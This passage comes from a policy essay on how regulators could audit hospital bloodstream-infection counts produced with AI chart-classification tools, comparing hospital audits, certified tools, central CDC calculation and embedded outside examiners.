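The culture list should come first, because every later step depends on it. Laboratories could send auditors a complete list of positive blood cultures without going through the infection prevention team. This wouldn't be fully independent, since many hospitals own their laboratories, but someone would have to alter laboratory records to hide a case. It would also save work, as CMS estimates that each selected hospital spends 80 hours a year compiling its lists for CLABSIs and urinary infections. To catch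 underculturing, auditors would also need the total number of blood cultures and a sample of patients who had a fever and new antibiotics but no culture.

Auditors can learn much more from the same number of charts if the hospital records why it excluded each case. The hospital with 500 candidate events, which reviewed only the cases its tool flagged, reported 90 infections and missed 10. The missed infections are among its 410 unreported cases, and a random sample of 20 of those cases has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Suppose the hospital had recorded 60 of the 410 as "secondary to another source", and seven of the ten missed infections are in that group. A random sample of 20 from the group has only about a 5% chance of containing none of the seven.

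The person who draws the sample needs to know why each case was excluded, but the person who reads the charts shouldn't know. A few charts should still come from the other 350 cases, or hospitals will learn which exclusions nobody checks. Reading 20 extra charts at each of 200 hospitals, at 25 minutes a chart, would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. CMS already spends $7.5 million a year on its validation contract.

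Planted test cases would solve a different problem, which is that a hospital may have too few real infections to test its tool on. An auditor could take charts from other hospitals, remove identifying details, have an outside panel label them, and run them through the hospital's tool. A hospital with six CLABSIs a year could then have its tool tested on 60 in an afternoon. If the tool misses one infection in ten, it has about a 0.2% chance of catching all 60.

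The auditor can also change one fact at a time. For the man with *Pseudomonas* in his blood, one version of the second X-ray report could describe a persistent infiltrate, another could say that the lungs are clear, and a third could keep the original "little change". The first two versions have definite answers. The third shows which answer the tool tends to give when the evidence is ambiguous.

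A vendor that learns what planted cases look like can tune the tool to pass, so auditors need to replace the cases regularly. Auditors should run them in a copy of the hospital's system, since a fictitious patient in the live records could endanger real ones, and must confirm that the copy has the same model and prompt. Preventionists should also classify some of the cases, because they can override the tool before the hospital reports its infections. Planted cases test how the hospital reads charts, not what its doctors write in them, so they can't replace an audit of real patients.

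With access to the tool's logs, an auditor can confirm that the version being tested is the one that produced last year's count, and can look for repeated runs and one-sided overrides.

CDC already requires hospitals to test software before they rely on it to count line-days. The electronic total must stay within 5% of a manual count for three months in a row, and auditors ask to see the evidence. A similar trial period would suit classifiers, but comparing totals would not be enough. The two reviewers who found 90 and 93 CLABSIs would have passed a 5% test, although they agreed on only 28 patients.

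### Who answers for the count

Each year, every hospital in CMS's quality programmes submits a form acknowledging that its data are complete and accurate. CMS introduced the form after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2006 that hospitals attest to their data. The acknowledgement covers everything the hospital submitted, whether an infection preventionist or a language model did most of the work of preparing it.

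Honest mistakes lead to corrections and perhaps a failed check. But according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CDC and CMS warned hospitals in the joint reminder that intentionally reporting wrong data or omitting required data may break the law. The agencies advised staff who learn of this to contact the inspector general, whose lawyers handle cases that can end in civil fines or exclusion from federal health programmes. These lawyers also work on cases under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, which allows it to recover three times its losses plus penalties.

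Infection counts don't appear on the bills that hospitals send to Medicare, so the government would have to show that a false count mattered to what Medicare paid, and that the hospital knew the count was false. The Act's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A hospital that tests its tool properly and misses a subtle flaw has a good defence, but one that learns its tool misses a tenth of infections and still reviews only the flagged cases has a much weaker one. Deliberate ignorance covers a hospital that chooses not to test its tool because it thinks not knowing is safer.

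Neither of CMS's supporting statements mentions AI. The closest federal rule is probably the requirement in CDC's manual that an infection preventionist make the final determination. On a plain reading, a language model may propose an answer, like any other assistant that screens charts, but may not make the decision. The hospital still submits the form, even if it negotiates a contract that makes the vendor pay for the tool's mistakes.

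## Deciding who should run the measurement

A hospital must sign its infection count, but someone else could produce it. A regulator could approve the software and lock its settings, calculate the count itself from patients' records, or send an examiner to work inside the hospital. All three arrangements would leave hospital staff to decide which tests to run and what to write in the chart, but they differ in who controls the later steps.

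| Arrangement | Patient records | Counting rules | Software | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own tool, with audits | Hospital | CDC's, as the hospital's prompt interprets them | Hospital | Hospital, unless an audit corrects it |
| Certified tool with locked settings | Hospital | CDC's, as the approved prompt interprets them | Vendor, within approved settings | Hospital |
| Regulator calculates from raw records | Hospital creates them, regulator collects them | CDC's, written as code | Regulator | Regulator |
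| Outside examiner in the hospital | Hospital, with full access for the examiner | CDC's, as the examiner reads them | Hospital | Examiner, or a hospital that the examiner can publicly contradict |

Letting the hospital run its own tool has advantages. Its staff know where their colleagues record things, they can fix a fault within days, and the regulator pays only for the audits. But if CMS checks a hospital's CLABSIs about once in 15 years, a prompt that undercounts them could stay in use even as the underlying model is replaced several times.

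### Certified tools

There appears to be no federal certification for AI tools that classify infections, but CDC already does something similar for simpler software. According to CDC's *NHSN eNewsletter* (2026), vendors whose products report antibiotic use must validate each new version against synthetic patient data. That works well for antibiotic use because the correct total can be calculated. Testing a CLABSI classifier would require charts labelled by an outside panel. CDC posts the antibiotic data for vendors to use, but a certifier would have to keep these charts secret.

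Once a tool passed, the certifier would lock the model, the prompt and the cut-off. This would stop the hospital from trying several prompts and keeping the one that gave the lowest infection count, and stop the vendor from replacing the model without telling anyone. If the certified version also logged every run, staff couldn't quietly rerun a doubtful case until the tool reported no infection.

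The hospital would still choose which certified tool to buy. Suppose two tools pass a test that requires 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The hospital has 500 candidate events, 100 of them real infections, and its preventionists read only the flagged charts and make no mistakes.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.6% | 96.4% |
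| Charts to read | 138 | 98 |
| Infections reported | 98 | 90 |

Tool B is more accurate, saves staff time and produces a lower infection count. Almost every hospital would prefer it, and vendors would learn to build tools like it. A certifier could prevent this by setting a much higher minimum for sensitivity than for specificity, or by requiring staff to read a sample of the charts the tool cleared and correcting the reported total for any missed infections they find.

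Locked settings also make mistakes slower to fix. CDC changes its definitions every January, so the certifier would have to retest every tool each autumn. A tool that passes on the certifier's charts may still do worse in a hospital that keeps its wound notes in an unusual place, so each hospital would also need a local test.

### The same algorithm for every hospital

The best evidence for taking the calculation away from hospitals is a 2010 study by Lin and colleagues. The medical centre that reported the lowest infection rate had the highest rate when the same algorithm was applied to every centre. The study compared rates over 41 year-long periods in 20 intensive care units, covering almost 166,000 line-days. The infection preventionists did their usual work without knowing they were part of a study.

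The researchers expected the two methods to produce different rates, and the median was 9.0 infections per 1,000 line-days by the algorithm and 3.3 by the preventionists' count. They also expected units with a high rate by one method to have a high rate by the other. A ranking can still be accurate if everyone undercounts by about the same proportion. But the correlation between the two sets of rates was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Within individual centres, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.83. Each centre's estimate is very imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences between centres (p < 0.001).

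The centre whose position reversed reported about a fifth of the rate the algorithm found. The medians for all the units suggest that a typical unit reported more than a third of the algorithm's rate. Patients comparing the published rates would have picked the centre that was worst by the common standard.

MDedge's *Bloodstream Infection Variations Put Hospital Comparisons in Doubt* reports the researchers' explanations for the variation, which are that preventionists classify ambiguous cases differently and that hospitals differ in how they take cultures, write notes and supervise surveillance. Using the same algorithm at every hospital removes the differences in classification but not those in culturing. A centre that took many cultures could have had a high rate by the algorithm partly because more of its samples picked up skin bacteria.

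Switzerland has tried central calculation on a larger scale. *First results of a national deployment* (Catho, Toko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which six hospital networks sent standardised data on their intensive care patients to a coordinating centre, which ran one algorithm on all of it. Setting this up took a median of 104 hours of IT work per hospital. The algorithm doesn't read notes. It rules out a line as the source of an infection with a recognised pathogen only if a specimen from another part of the body, such as urine or the airways, grew the same organism within 72 hours. It would therefore count the man with *Pseudomonas* in his blood as a CLABSI case, whatever the radiologist wrote, unless a culture of his airways had also grown *Pseudomonas*.

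When a catheter's insertion or removal date was missing, the researchers used the dates when the patient entered and left intensive care. This is a sensible default for a measure that hospitals might want to skew, because a missing date makes an infection more likely to count.

But the hospitals still supplied their own totals of catheter-days, and these varied strangely. One network reported 44,868 catheter-days for 34,792 patient-days, presumably because it counted patients with two catheters twice. Another reported only 41 catheter-days for every 100 patient-days. Real differences in catheter use may explain some of the gap. The choice of denominator also changes the ranking. The network with more catheter-days than patient-days had the second-lowest infection rate per catheter-day but the second-highest per patient-day.

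Geneva University Hospitals was both the study's coordinating centre and one of its six networks. That matters little in a research project with no money at stake, but in a payment programme it would put one competitor in charge of everyone's count.

### How CDC plans to calculate infections itself

American hospitals already send most of their infection reports electronically. In 2025, 71% of the bloodstream infection records in NHSN arrived as imported files, according to CDC. But those files contain the hospital's conclusion that an infection occurred. CDC's new "digital quality measures" collect the underlying records and leave the conclusion to CDC. CDC's *Spring 2026 NHSN Vendor Webinar* (2026) describes the process, which works roughly like this:

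1. The hospital matches its local codes for wards, drugs, tests and specimens to national terms and opens a connection that uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.
2. CDC's software, NHSNLink, pulls patient-level data through that connection for every inpatient, emergency, observation and short-stay visit in the period. It can read the hospital's records but can't change them.
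3. CDC cleans the data and calculates the measures centrally.
4. CDC can calculate several measures from the same data, and can change a definition after the data have arrived.

Being able to change a definition later would have helped in 2015, when new rules sharply shifted the national infection ratios. With the raw records, CDC could have applied the old and new rules to the same patients and published the difference.

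One of the first of these measures is hospital-onset bacteraemia and fungaemia (HOB), the proposed replacement for CLABSI described earlier. HOB counts positive blood cultures from the fourth day in hospital onwards, mostly regardless of their source. The man's culture on 9 June, his ninth day, would count. Nobody would need to decide whether "little change" on an X-ray means a persistent infiltrate, and a call from the unit's director would not change the result.

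HOB is still at an early stage. In April 2026, 12 sites were exchanging data with CDC in this way, and three were sending data for HOB and checking CDC's results. CDC was looking for more volunteers but offered no funding. By June, CDC planned to open HOB for voluntary reporting in 2027. HOB isn't among the six measures that determine the 1% payment cut, and CLABSI isn't on CDC's list of digital measures in development. For now, hospitals will keep classifying the CLABSIs that affect their payments.

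Central calculation moves some of the work and some of the risk of error to the hospital's IT department. CDC's *National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) Supporting Statement A* expects the burden to shift from infection preventionists to the technical staff who map the data. If those staff give one laboratory's blood cultures the wrong code, the cultures could disappear from the count without anyone having judged a case. CDC could catch this by comparing the number of blood cultures it receives with the laboratory's own total.

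Pooling whole records also makes privacy protections more important. All hospitals must accept an updated participation agreement by 1 June 2027 to keep reporting. CDC says new wording in the agreement limits the use of patient-level data to public health surveillance and healthcare preparedness.

### What hospitals can still bend under HOB

Suppose a hospital has 30 HOB events in a year, and 10 of them are also CLABSIs. If its preventionists attribute two of the 10 to pneumonia, the CLABSI count falls by 20% and the HOB count stays at 30. If doctors instead stop ordering the cultures that would have produced a tenth of the positive results, both counts fall by about a tenth. Measuring HOB therefore protects against biased attribution but not against doctors ordering too few cultures.

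A regulator with the raw records could compare hospitals' culture rates and search for patients who had a fever and new antibiotics but no culture, which hospitals have little reason to do themselves. But CDC told vendors in April that hospitals' systems don't yet fully translate some data into the standard format, including records of which drugs nurses have given.

The date limit creates a smaller incentive. A culture from the third day doesn't count but one from the fourth day does, so a hospital gains if staff draw blood from a feverish patient just before midnight on the third day. Fortunately, drawing cultures promptly is usually good care.

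The main drawback of HOB is that it counts infections the hospital may have been unable to prevent. Schrank, Leekha and colleagues (2026), in *Development and implementation of a quality improvement framework*, had teams review individual HOB cases, and 57% of the reviews found something the hospital could act on. At that rate, a hospital with 30 events would find nothing to change after about 13 of them. An actionable finding doesn't prove that the infection was preventable, so the preventable share could be lower than 57%. Burn patients are an extreme case. Infection Control Today covers a study in which patients with burns over more than 30% of the body had far more bloodstream infections than those with small burns, and only 19 episodes met the CLABSI definition. A hospital with a large burn unit would look dangerous under HOB even if its care were excellent.

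CDC would have to adjust for such differences, and patient-level data should make the adjustment better. But if CDC predicts more infections for patients with more recorded illnesses, hospitals would have a new way to lower their ratio, by recording more illnesses. A hospital with 30 infections and 30 predicted has a ratio of 1.00. If fuller coding raised the prediction to 33, the ratio would fall to 0.91. Hospitals already have AI tools that find extra diagnoses for billing.

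Simple definitions still involve choices. *Hospital-onset bacteraemia and fungaemia as a novel automated surveillance indicator* applied one definition at four European university hospitals, counting events from two days after admission, and found rates of 1.0 to 2.2 per 1,000 patient-days. Skin bacteria and similar organisms made up between 15% and 28% of the events, even though the definition required two positive cultures. Changing the rule for those organisms could move one hospital's count nearly twice as much as another's. But the rule would be public and the same for every hospital, unlike a preventionist's habits or a hospital's private prompt.

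Researchers disagree about whether hospital-onset bacteremia (HOB) should replace central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI) as a measure. Young, Valdez and Jenkins (2026), in *Patient Harm Events*, describe HOB as a proposed alternative to some CMS measures, and note that manual classification always produces some discrepancies. Catho and colleagues prefer to keep counting CLABSIs because staff know how to respond to them, for example by improving how they insert and clean catheters. A rise in HOB, by contrast, could come from the lungs, the bladder, the gut or a burn.

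If CDC also counted pneumonia, a hospital that attributed a bloodstream infection to the lungs would move the case into another count instead of removing it from its record. CDC is developing a digital measure of pneumonia in patients who are not on ventilators. This measure would weaken the incentive to find pneumonia in ambiguous X-rays, but only if CMS gave it similar weight to bloodstream infections in payment.

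### Most hospital sepsis falls outside the reported measures

An independent count is of limited use if it covers few of the infections that harm patients. In a study of sepsis (the life-threatening reaction to infection) that began in hospital, only 13% of cases met the criteria for a reportable infection (reported in Taylor, *Only 13% of hospital-onset sepsis meets HAI reporting criteria*, September 2026). A hospital could classify every CLABSI correctly and still have most of its sepsis missing from the figures CMS uses to judge it.

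Manzoor, Klompas and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller share at nine Massachusetts hospitals. They used CDC's electronic criteria to identify sepsis that began on the fourth hospital day or later, and doctors reviewed 224 of the events. Only 11, or about 5%, were infections that hospitals must report to CMS. Mortality among patients with hospital-onset sepsis was 35%. (The conference abstract is filed under the title of an unrelated study of faecal transplants.)

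The doctors then reviewed 100 of the infections and thought better care might have prevented 30 of them. The most common problems were delays in treating an infection the patient already had, followed by gaps in preventing lung infections, such as poor oral care. Lapses in the usual precautions for catheters and other devices accounted for only 7%. Hospitals that concentrate on the infections in their CMS score may therefore be neglecting larger opportunities to prevent harm.

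But the same study shows why nobody should attach payments to an automated sepsis count yet. The reviewers found no infection in 42 of the 224 events (19%) and judged infection only possible in another 82. The computer applied the same criteria to everyone, so no hospital could argue for a lower count, but many of the events it counted may not have been infections.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

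An outside examiner can use judgement where a fixed algorithm can't, but may not stay independent of the people being examined. The best experimental evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants over two years. The regulator's side assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants kept the usual system.

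Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the usual one. This modest reduction matters for the hospital case because it shows that honest measurement can change an organisation's performance as well as the report of it.

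The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would have achieved separately. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

Those incentives exist in infection reporting too. If hospitals choose and pay the firm that certifies their tool, or the outside reader who reviews their overrides, that firm or reader will know that being strict could lose them a customer. CMS could instead collect a fee from every hospital, assign readers at random and have a second reader recheck some of the charts, and the use of language models wouldn't make this harder.

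Assigning the software at random would be less practical. An auditor can visit a different plant next year, but a hospital needs weeks or months to connect a new tool to its records. It would be easier to let the hospital keep its tool and send a random sample of its charts to outside readers, who could use a different model to help them.

Repeat measurements also work differently for infections than for emissions. In Gujarat, technicians could put a probe in the same chimney and get a physical reading. An infection examiner rereads a chart that the hospital's own staff wrote, and if nobody drew blood, there may be no result to check. But a saved chart, unlike a chimney's emissions, doesn't change from day to day, so an examiner can rerun the hospital's model on exactly the same evidence. Central payment removes a reason to bias the result, but it doesn't correct unintentional errors, such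 as a model misreading "little change".

### Examiners inside AI companies

Two AI developers recently gave outside examiners access to their operations. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

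In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed part of the company's work and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An examiner working on site at the hospital, with access similar to an employee's, could see much that an ordinary audit misses. The examiner could open the live record instead of the hospital's PDF copy, compare the laboratory's list of cultures with the tool's log, watch how staff use the tool, and read the messages that ask doctors to document another source of infection. The examiner could also test the tool on planted cases without warning.

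The companies negotiated the terms, which weakens the comparison with bank examiners. A bank can't choose its government examiner or decide which part of its accounts the examiner may see. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that these details matter, because an examiner who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for CMS to appoint hospital examiners, set their scope and rotate them regularly so that they don't become too close to the staff.

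When findings are published, a hospital has to protect patients' names, and a vendor may have a fair claim to keep parts of its software confidential, but neither is a reason to redact the number of infections that the tool missed. Delaying the findings can also do damage, because a hospital's last chance to correct its January cases for CMS is in mid-August. If an examiner found a fault in early July and the hospital could hold back the finding for 60 days, the uncorrected count would go into the payment calculation. The examiner should be able to tell CMS immediately, even if the public report comes later.

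Paying examiners to read charts would cost about $11 million a year, compared with the $7.5 million that CMS now spends on its validation contract. The estimate assumes that they would read 100 charts a year at each of the 2,891 hospitals in the penalty programme, at 25 minutes a chart. That would take about 120,000 hours, or the work of roughly 70 people, at an assumed $150,000 each. Travel, software testing and interviews would add to the cost.

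### Matching the arrangement to the failure

CMS can use more than one arrangement, so that the methods check one another. Suppose two similar hospitals each have 30 HOB events, but one reports 10 CLABSIs and the other reports 3. The second hospital may take better care of its catheters, but then it would probably have fewer HOB events too, unless its patients had more infections from other sources. An examiner could check whether the second hospital underreported by reading the 27 cases it didn't report as CLABSIs, which would take about 11 hours.

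While CDC develops HOB, its most practical use seems to be selecting hospitals for examination. CDC would count the cultures taken and how many were positive, hospitals would keep classifying CLABSIs, and CMS would send examiners where the figures were inconsistent. Selecting hospitals this way requires less precision than setting their payments, because a hospital wrongly selected because of its burn unit would lose some staff time instead of 1% of its Medicare payments. Certification of the tools could come later, once the examiners had collected enough difficult charts to test them properly.

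| Arrangement | Failures it stops | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own tool, with audits | Errors common enough to appear in a small sample of charts | Biased prompts and cut-offs between audits; one-sided overrides; queries that change the chart; underculturing |
| Certified tool with locked settings | Choosing a prompt for its count; unannounced model changes; repeated runs, if the tool logs them | Buying the approved tool that counts lowest; missing documents; one-sided overrides; the same error at every hospital that uses the tool; underculturing |
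| Regulator calculates HOB from raw records | Biased attribution to another source; biased prompts; overrides by hospital staff | Underculturing, unless the regulator looks for it; wrongly coded data; extra diagnoses that raise the prediction; penalties for infections nobody could prevent |
| Outside examiner in the hospital | Biased settings, one-sided overrides and one-sided queries, if the examiner also reads cleared charts | Cultures nobody took; flaws in CDC's definitions; leniency, if the hospital chooses or pays the examiner; findings that the hospital can redact or delay |
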